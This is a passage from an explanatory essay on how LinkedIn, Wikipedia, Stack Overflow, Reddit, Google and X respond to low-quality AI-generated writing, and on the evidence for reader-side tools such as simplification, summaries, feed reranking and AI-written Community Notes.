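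To build the filter, LinkedIn's editors labelled thousands of posts as generic or original, using detailed definitions. Several people usually reviewed each post, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, and the company then trained software on their labels. The filter's success depends on whether the editors can agree. LinkedIn's definitions may help them agree more often than the copy-editors in the study by Shaib and colleagues, whose verdicts on slop matched no more often than expected by chance.

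LinkedIn says its system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time in early tests, but The Next Web notes that the company shared no data on false positives. Without that data, the 94% figure is little help in judging the risk to good writers. If 30% of posts were generic, about one demotion in 40 would be a mistake at a false positive rate of 1%, and one in five at a rate of 10%.

LinkedIn has stronger evidence against automated comments. It had already banned tools that write them, but members kept using the tools because comments attract attention and can make the ranking software treat a post as popular. The new filter uses how fast and how often an account comments, as well as the wording. A person who writes like a model is unlikely to comment as fast as a program, so this should protect some people who would be flagged on style alone.

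On 30 July, LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on every post. Hari Srinivasan, the chief product officer, wrote that "Slop is hard to define and the definition changes" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). Members' reports help the company adjust its software. Reporting a post also changes the member's own feed, which will probably show less from that author. According to Social Media Today, LinkedIn reduces a post's wider reach only if many members report it.

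LinkedIn's internal definition of slop concerns a post's quality, although the name of the option suggests a rule about whether AI wrote it. Sam Corrao Clannon, who leads LinkedIn's products for creators, describes slop as content that may look polished but "lacks substance", with no particular experience, perspective or insight. Because most readers can't recognise AI text but can say when a post taught them nothing, a report is better evidence that a reader found a post empty than that a model wrote it.

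Press accounts differ on how many automated comments LinkedIn blocks. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article puts the number at billions in a few months. TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* (2026) quotes Srinivasan as saying that the company catches "hundreds of thousands" of automated comment attempts a day and had blocked "billions of other automation attempts" in the previous couple of months. Hundreds of thousands a day would total less than 60 million in two months, so the billions must be mostly something else, such as automated posting. Both numbers reflect how much LinkedIn blocks and how persistently the programs try, but not how many automated comments get through.

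### What a 40% fall in views means

More than a million people used the slop button in its first two weeks, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026). That is fewer than one in a thousand of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, though many of them may rarely open the site. The count shows that many people dislike what they see, but it doesn't measure how common slop is.

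The 40% fall in views is closer to a measure of what readers see, but it covers only posts that LinkedIn has classified as slop, so it leaves out any slop the filter misses. TechSpot points out that it also doesn't show whether members are publishing less AI-generated content.

Suppose that of every 1,000 post views, 400 are of generic posts and the filter recognises 250 of those. A 40% cut removes 100 views. If the feed fills the gap with posts the filter has passed, in their existing proportions, 80 of the replacements are worthwhile and 20 are generic ones that it missed:

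| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, recognised by the filter | 250 | 150 |
| Generic, missed by the filter | 150 | 170 |
| Worthwhile | 600 | 680 |

Views of generic posts have fallen from 400 to 320, a drop of 20% rather than 40%. Readers are still better off because 68% of what they see is now worthwhile, up from 60%. The gain would be smaller if the filter missed more posts.

The recorded fall in views of slop could also exaggerate the improvement if authors learn to avoid the filter. Someone who deletes every "it's not X, it's Y" from a post that says little may get it past the software, and its views would then go uncounted. LinkedIn also changed its detection systems during the same weeks, so part of the fall could come from a change in what it counted, unless it applied one version of the classifier to both periods. TechRadar's reporter still found plenty of slop in the feed,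 though that is one person's experience.

These figures don't show whether members learn more from LinkedIn than before. The company could find out by switching the filter off for a random group of members, then asking all members which posts were worth reading.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that authors have noticed the demotion. Slashdot's *LinkedIn Fights AI Slop, Now 40% of Its Long-Form Posts* (2026) reports that Dan Roth, LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, told CNN that people now run a post through a chatbot, see it perform poorly and ask his staff why. The staff ask in return whether the author enjoyed reading it. AI-assisted posts used to get slightly more engagement than the same author's other posts, at least until February 2026, when the data in that study end. If demotion has reversed that advantage, authors have a reason to write differently, though Roth's account doesn't show how many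 do.

### Wikipedia's ban and its exceptions

English Wikipedia's rules became stricter in stages. In August 2025 its editors adopted a speedy deletion policy that lets an administrator delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it plainly came from a model without human review. The accepted evidence includes references to nonexistent works and phrases in which the chatbot addresses its user. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that an early guideline covered only articles that a model had generated from scratch, and that many editors regarded it as a placeholder.

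On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors extended the ban to new text in existing articles and to rewriting, by a vote of 40 to 2 according to Information Age. The stated reason is that model-written text often breaks Wikipedia's core content policies, which require neutral writing, reliable sources that readers can check, and no original research. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* also quotes a complaint that more and more administrative reports were about language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed".

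A ban on AI-written articles is a rule about their origin, but it serves a purpose related to quality. Wiki Education's review showed that articles flagged as AI-written often cite sources that don't support their claims. With a ban, volunteers don't have to prove, sentence by sentence, that an article is unreliable.

The exceptions fit this purpose. Editors may have a model suggest copyedits to their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also machine-translate articles from other language editions. A rule concerned only with wording would forbid this, since a model chooses every word of a translation, but the facts and sources come from an article that people have already had a chance to check.

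German Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in February 2026 with almost two thirds of the vote, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. It too allows machine translation, and it lets editors use AI to find errors and do research.

Volunteers also maintain a public list of signs of AI writing. It includes inflated claims about a subject's importance, promotional adjectives, stock contrasts such as "not just X, but Y", and formatting left over from a chatbot. The list helps editors decide which articles to check first, but it can't prove that a model wrote a text, because people wrote that way before models did. According to heise online, the English guideline therefore tells editors not to reject a text for its style alone, but to consider whether it complies with the content policies and what else its author has recently changed.

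It's hard to say how much text the ban affects. One indication is that the detector flagged 5.8% of the new articles in the Wiki Education review. Those articles predate the ban and came from participants in the organisation's own programmes, who may use AI more or less than other editors do. Wiki Education had also spot-checked its new editors' citations since ChatGPT's release and talked to participants about AI, which may have lowered the share. A lower share after March 2026 would suggest that editors were complying, but a fall in the proportion of sentences with unsupported citations would be better evidence that readers had benefited.

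### Stack Overflow, Reddit and Google

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release. Its moderators said the answers were too often wrong but usually looked right, and that people could post them faster than volunteers could check them. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing most posts on suspicion of AI use because it believed they were wrongly accusing many people. Moderators went on strike, and in August the two sides agreed on what evidence would justify a removal.

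The ban evidently didn't end AI use on Stack Overflow, since Shan and Qiu could study people who wrote answers with it. It may still have kept out many bad answers. Programmers can often test an answer by running the code, a check on quality that an encyclopedia lacks. But someone has to run the code, and the moderators originally complained that answers arrived too fast for that.

Reddit leaves most decisions to the volunteers who run its communities. Gao and colleagues cite work by Lloyd and colleagues that mapped these communities' rules for AI content. A forum for personal stories can ban generated text while one for experimenting with chatbots welcomes it. The company itself acts against spam, and *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists it among the platforms that had recently increased enforcement against AI-generated spam.

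In Pangram's data, Reddit had a far smaller share of AI posts than LinkedIn. Reddit's moderators may explain some of the difference, but the comparison can't show how much. Reddit users are also mostly anonymous and have less reason to polish a professional image, and until July 2026 LinkedIn showed a rewriting tool to anyone who started a post.

Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have forbidden "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help people, whether a model, a person or both wrote them. The rule covers a firm that pays people to write 10,000 near-identical pages about plumbers in different towns, but not a plumber who uses a model to write one honest price list. Google said that this rule and changes to its ranking had together reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. Like LinkedIn's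 40%, this is a company's own measurement of a category that it defines. Graphite's finding that AI articles mostly don't appear in Google is consistent with the spam rule having an effect, but ordinary ranking could also explain it.

Search rankings also affect what people post elsewhere. When the link-sharing site Digg launched a test version of its new service, its staff saw spammers pointing out that links from Digg still improved Google rankings. Automated accounts arrived within hours. In March 2026, Digg shut down its app and laid off staff, saying it needed time to deal with the bots, Rogelberg reports. Smaller sites may depend on how well Google enforces its rule, because spammers have little reason to post links that don't help them in search.

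### Mistakes and misused reports

A wrong demotion is harder to notice than a wrong removal. A Wikipedia editor whose article disappears can find the deletion in a public log and ask an administrator to reverse it. A LinkedIn author whose post is demoted sees only that few people read it, which also happens to good posts. LinkedIn now privately notifies authors whose posts draw enough reports, and according to SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting 'AI slop' after previously encouraging it* (2026), the company presents the notice as encouragement to improve. An author can at least learn from the notice that readers complained, but not which sentence they objected to.

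Reduced reach also hurts some authors more than others. Suppose a post would normally reach 3,000 people. If LinkedIn limits it to the author's own network, an executive whose network includes 2,500 of those readers loses a sixth of the audience, while a newcomer with 60 connections loses 98%. The newcomer may be someone defenders of AI-assisted writing want to help, such as an engineer who knows the subject well but writes poor English. Roth says "not everyone is a born communicator", so the company isn't against AI. But LinkedIn's staff give writing advice to executives and subject experts, while other members get only the notice.

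A report button also gives people a new way to punish opinions they dislike. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* found that online accusations of AI use already depend little on how the accused person writes. Srinivasan says that no single report determines a post's reach and that LinkedIn has safeguards against unfair targeting, but the company hasn't explained how they work.

Counting reports as a share of views would be a sensible safeguard. If 100,000 people see a controversial post and 0.2% report it, it gets 200 reports. If 1,000 people see an empty post and 5% report it, it gets only 50. A limit based on the number of reports would demote the controversial post first, although readers of the empty one were 25 times as likely to report it. Even a share can mislead when a group organises to report someone, so a platform would also need to check whether the reports came from people who normally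 see that author's posts.

Volunteers do most of the work of enforcing these rules. LinkedIn can hire former journalists to label posts and use software to apply their judgements across the site. Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Overflow depend on volunteers, who could spend that time improving articles or answering questions. A simple ban saves them some time by making cases quicker to decide, but it saves less when every suspected text leads to an argument about whether AI wrote it. This is one reason Wikipedia's guideline directs editors to focus on the content.

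### Selling the tools and policing the results

LinkedIn helped create the problem it is now trying to solve. In 2023 it launched "collaborative articles", AI-generated pieces on thousands of career topics to which members added advice. Contributors could earn a "top voice" badge. Fortune (2024) reported that some critics called the results "AI word salad". When LinkedIn announced its filter in May 2026, its post editor still had a prominent button for rewriting with AI.

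Social Media Today called this a paradox because LinkedIn was encouraging members to use AI while limiting how far they could rely on it. LinkedIn replies that AI help is fine if a post represents the author's own voice and perspective. That position is coherent, but a button that rewrites a whole post in one click makes that rule hard to follow. LinkedIn also has a commercial reason to want more posts, and Lorenzetti said in May that members were creating 14% more content than a year earlier. But Roth says members may leave for other platforms if too many posts sound the same.

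In July, LinkedIn replaced its "enhance your post" tool with one that only proofreads. This may help readers in a way that no filter can, because proofreading keeps the author's facts and length, while a filter acts only after a padded post is published. Change.org's petitions show how much a built-in tool can affect what people post. However, LinkedIn members can still paste their drafts into Claude or Gemini, and Roth says many do.

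## Can AI tools on the reader's side restore clarity?

Readers can deal with padded or confusing posts themselves. They can ask a model to summarise a post or rewrite it in plainer language, use software to filter or reorder their feed, or rely on notes that add missing context. The evidence is best for plainer rewrites. In controlled trials, people who read a simplified version of a difficult text answered more questions about it correctly than people who read the original. AI-written notes also do well on X, where human raters decide which ones to display. There is much less evidence that summaries and filters lead readers to better writing. Models that rewrite or summarise a text also often change how certain its claims sound.

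### Trials of plainer language

At Google, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) built a simplifier from several Gemini models, which they describe in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. One model rewrites the text and another rates how readable the result is. A third splits the original into single claims, looks for each one in the rewrite, and counts anything missing, invented or distorted as an error. A fourth revises the first model's instructions, and the cycle starts again. It ran 824 times in search of the highest

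score = readability (1 to 10) − weighted errors / 10

A missing claim has a weight of 2, so one extra point of readability offsets five missing claims. This weighting is lenient, since the texts used to develop the simplifier averaged only 62 words.

The researchers then gave 4,563 adults passages on subjects they had no background in, with two multiple-choice questions on each. People who read the original passages got 44.3% of the answers right, and people who read the simplified ones got 48.2% (95% interval for the gain 1.6 to 6.3 points). The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical papers, 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. The gain was about the same when people had to answer without seeing the text.

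A German trial of medical documents, *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026), found an even larger gain. The researchers randomly gave 576 hospital patients either an original document or ChatGPT's simplified version. Patients with the simplified version answered 82.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.2% for the others. For a scan report, the figures were 80.3% and 53.7%. But the trial used only five documents, and for each one the researchers generated ten simplified versions and picked one they had checked for completeness, whereas a patient who pastes a report into a chatbot gets a single unchecked version.

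Other studies measure only whether people feel they understand. In *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review of AI-written clinic letters, 15 patient representatives rated their understanding of a diagnosis at 4.41 out of 5 with a simplified letter and 2.61 with the original. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on most readability formulas. The formulas may have missed a real improvement, but people can also feel they understand when they don't. In the Google trial, readers became more confident about passages on literature and biology, though the study does not highlight a gain in correct answers for those subjects.

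All these trials used difficult texts, some of them written by experts for other experts. A typical AI-assisted post is easier to read but longer than it needs to be. In the Google trial, the gains tended to be smaller on questions that people could already answer from the original text. Simplification is therefore more likely to help someone reading a scan report than someone reading LinkedIn posts.

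### Claims that come out too certain

A rewrite can keep every fact and still mislead by turning "may" into "is". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that named a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed. A model's paraphrase dropped the uncertainty and attributed the finding to the disease.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and rewrite scientific findings as newspaper copy. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain, with the original unlabeled. The table gives the results for the most capable model tested from each of three companies.

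| Model | News rewrites that changed certainty | News rewrites that raised it | Medical paraphrases that changed certainty | Medical paraphrases that raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 27% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 19% | 16% |

In the news task, GPT-5.4 made claims less certain twice as often as more certain, so the bias towards confidence isn't universal. Human journalists changed the certainty of the same findings in 24% of cases, though they were not following the same instructions. People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so some of these changes must be slight. Still, the model used to compare certainty matched the average human verdict at least as well as a typical person did.

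Models from 2026 still have this problem. Companies have released stronger models since, but greater capability may not solve it, because each company's larger models were not consistently better than its smaller ones.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, a 2025 study of 4,900 summaries by ten models, found that most models stated results more broadly than the original papers did. Three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the rate of overgeneralisation, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. More specific instructions seem to work better. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty, the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%.

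Models also leave things out. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tracks whether models keep particular findings from clinical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, kept 55% of them when summarising for clinicians and only 33% when rewriting for patients. A more careful prompt raised these figures to 68% and 37%. Stephan and colleagues, by contrast, found nothing missing from any of their 50 simplified documents. They told ChatGPT to preserve all the clinical content. They also checked the results against their own lists, so the two studies may differ in what they counted as missing.

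There is still a good case for using models to summarise. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred models' summaries to human ones and found fewer invented facts in them. But a summary with no invented facts can still omit an important qualification, such as that a drug worked only in mice.

### Summaries above a discussion

A summary at the top of a thread changes what people write as well as what they read. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered online experiments, meaning that the researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance. Participants could join discussions of political and social issues on simulated social media sites, with or without AI-generated summaries.

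The summaries raised the quality of people's comments and did not systematically make them more toxic or negative, but they reduced engagement with the threads. Comments also became closer in meaning to the summary, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the summary anchors the discussion.

Fewer but better comments could benefit people who read a thread without commenting. But part of the gain in quality may come from commenters repeating the summary's points, which adds nothing for a reader who has already seen the summary. Points that the summary omits may also get too little discussion. Suppose 40 people reply to a question about boiler pressure and one mentions the expansion vessel. If the summary lists only the three most common answers, later visitors will probably discuss those three. A summary that also listed unusual answers, with links to them, would reduce this risk.

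### Reordering the feed

A browser extension can intercept a feed before it appears, have a model score each post, and reorder the posts. Researchers have used this method mainly to reduce political hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) scored political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence, and moved down any post that expressed at least four of them. The experiment had 1,256 participants. After a week, those who were shown fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. They also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, and their engagement didn't measurably change.

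A larger trial had mixed results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their usual feeds or use one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, and followed them for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and reasoning, and another added news from 95 credible sources. On average, the alternative feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. People using them spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat worse experiences on social media.

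The new feeds had no detectable effect on people's knowledge of the news. This result is the most relevant to information quality, but it averages all five feeds, and only the one with added news was meant to increase knowledge. Neither trial ranked posts by clarity, density or accuracy. Both show that reordering a feed is practical and can affect readers, but not that it can lead them to better writing.

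Readers could instead set the ranking themselves. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that people type requests such as "show me more posts about PEPFAR", the US programme against AIDS abroad. The site would keep a list of these requests and let people strengthen or weaken each one. The proposal is partly meant to let people act on their considered preferences, since an ordinary feed learns from whatever they click on out of habit.

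However, people find it hard to describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an interactive interview to draw out people's preferences for a custom feed on the social network Bluesky. Participants preferred the resulting feed to one based on their own written description. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) compared three sets of feed controls in a study of ten people. Participants used broad settings to choose a direction, buttons on posts to refine it, and filters to remove content. They cared most about being able to see what a setting had done and correct it. Both studies measured what people liked, which may differ from what informs them.

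### Filters available now

Most platform controls against AI slop are for pictures and video, so a padded written post will usually get past them. Pinterest has a switch for AI images, and YouTube asks creators to disclose AI edits, although Quartz reports that the disclosure tags disappear when someone uploads the video again. An Agence France-Presse report in The News also describes the new filters as a response to shoddy images and videos.

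For text, the simplest filter hides posts that contain chosen words. *How to Block AI-Generated Spam and AI Slop in Social Feeds*, a page by Filter Everything Online, which makes such a tool, recommends filtering phrases like "copy this prompt" and "AI wrote this". This catches posts that advertise their use of AI, but misses an AI-written article about boilers, which has no reason to include such a phrase. It also hides a person's complaint that "AI wrote this".

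Extensions that run a detector, such as Pangram's, can recognise AI text even when it contains no telltale phrase, but they don't judge whether a post is good. Daniel Romero, a professor at the University of Michigan, told NBC News that a major difficulty in removing slop is telling AI content from ordinary spam (Hindi, 2026). Platforms with a rule against AI have to make that distinction, but it doesn't matter to readers who want to avoid both.

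A more useful filter would have a model judge each post against a request such as "hide posts that take more than 200 words to make one point". Current models could probably do this fairly well. The reader would still need to check the hidden posts now and then to catch the filter's mistakes.

### Notes that people rate

Community Notes on X adds context to misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, other volunteers rate them, and X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers can contribute AI programs that write notes, but only people can rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour.

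X doesn't simply average the ratings. In outline, it fits them to the model

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

and displays notes whose helpfulness is high enough. Suppose the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and the two political sides have viewpoints of −1 and +1. If 80 people on one side rate a note 1 and 20 on the other rate it 0, its average rating is 0.8. But the model attributes most of that to slant, and the note's helpfulness is only 0.2. A second note that averages 0.7 on both sides has no slant and a helpfulness of 0.4, so it does better despite its lower average. The calculation also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.

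AI notes do well under this system. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on it, publishing 1,614 notes in three months. They compared its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. The advantage was smaller among raters on the right, and there was little or none on posts about AI-generated content.

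Even so, X displayed only 13% of these AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found a higher display rate for AI notes (18.0%) than for human ones (8.9%), but it compared all notes on the site, not just those on the same posts.

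In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, describe an AI program that writes notes. It predicts which posts need a note, drafts several, rejects weak ones, and deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed while using 22% of the volunteers' ratings. AI writers have helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86%, and no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a displayed note.

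More notes should reduce the number of people misled, because Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But a shortage of raters now limits the system. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined 19,146 versions of notes that an AI drafted and then revised in response to volunteers' suggestions. The revisions made the notes more helpful, but X displayed these notes less often than others, largely because too few people rated them.

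Community Notes addresses only one of the problems that AI-assisted writing can cause, which is false information. A note can correct a false statistic, but there is nothing to correct in a 400-word post that makes no false claims. According to R Street Institute, raters' most common criticism of AI notes was that they were unnecessary.

### Expanding and then shortening

Many of these tools shorten text that a writer's tool has just expanded. The parent on Mill Road gives a model 28 words of notes, the model produces 500 words, and a councillor's model shortens them again. The summary might read: "Residents want a zebra crossing on Mill Road after repeated accidents, arguing that safety should come before cost." This keeps the road and the request, but it changes "two children hit since March" to "repeated accidents" and omits the 400 metres to the nearest crossing and the council's refusal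 in 2024. By the data-processing inequality, the summary can't recover anything about the parent's case that the essay lost.

Facts can be lost both when AI expands an author's notes into an essay and when AI summarises that essay for the reader. If the expansion keeps 90% of the author's facts and the summary keeps 55% of those, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with clinical findings, about half survive. The summary may also include the model's additions in place of the author's facts. If the essay makes 20 points, five of them the author's, and the summary picks five at random, it will include only 1.25 of the author's points on average. A good summariser will favour specific facts over general ones, but at best it recovers what was in the original notes.

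Belem and colleagues tested a similar chain by having models paraphrase their own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first rewrite. With radiology reports, the change kept growing, and the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% to 40%. That share would have reached 67% if each rewrite had independently made a fifth of the sentences more certain, so repeated rewriting does less damage than that calculation suggests. Still, a reader who gets a summary of an expanded text is at least two rewrites away from what the author meant.

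Authors would often serve readers better by publishing their notes. The notes take seconds to read and keep the author's "probably" and "I think". The councillor knows the road and can read them as they are, and a reader who doesn't know the town can ask a model to explain them. Publishing the prompt can also show readers that the author supplied no facts, as when the whole prompt is "write a petition about road safety".

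But notes can be cryptic or contain private details, and after fifty exchanges with a chatbot the author has no short prompt to publish. Making every reader decode shorthand also wastes time. If an author spends ten minutes turning the notes into three clear sentences and saves each of 500 readers one minute, the readers together save more than eight hours. A model can help if the author asks it to clarify the notes without lengthening them. Authors who want a longer version can put it below the short one.

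### Relying on one summary

Readers who rely on the same summary are more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people read a report and each has a 10% chance of missing an important caveat. About 100 will miss it, and the other 900 can correct them. If everyone reads the same summary instead, and it has a 10% chance of omitting the caveat, there is a 90% chance that nobody misses it and a 10% chance that everybody does. The average number of mistakes is the same, but if the summary omits the caveat, no reader can correct the others. Using several chatbots reduces this risk less than one might expect, because different models tend to write similar things.

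Community Notes is similarly concentrated. Indicator, a publication that analysed X's data, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. An earlier analysis in Columbia Journalism Review put the daily share of eight such accounts at 5% to 10%. Indicator warns that the choice of topics and languages now reflects how a few people have set up their programs. Human raters can reject bad notes, but rating doesn't add notes on the topics or in the languages that the programs miss.

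Readers who are satisfied with a summary also have less reason to open the source. Heseltine and colleagues saw this in their simulated threads, where engagement fell. On a real forum, people who write answers might then get fewer readers and less thanks, and some might stop writing. AI notes also depend on other people's work. R Street Institute found that every AI note on X had at least one link, often to news agencies or fact-checkers such as Reuters and Snopes. If readers read only the note, these organisations may earn less from their reporting, and the AI programs will eventually have less to cite.
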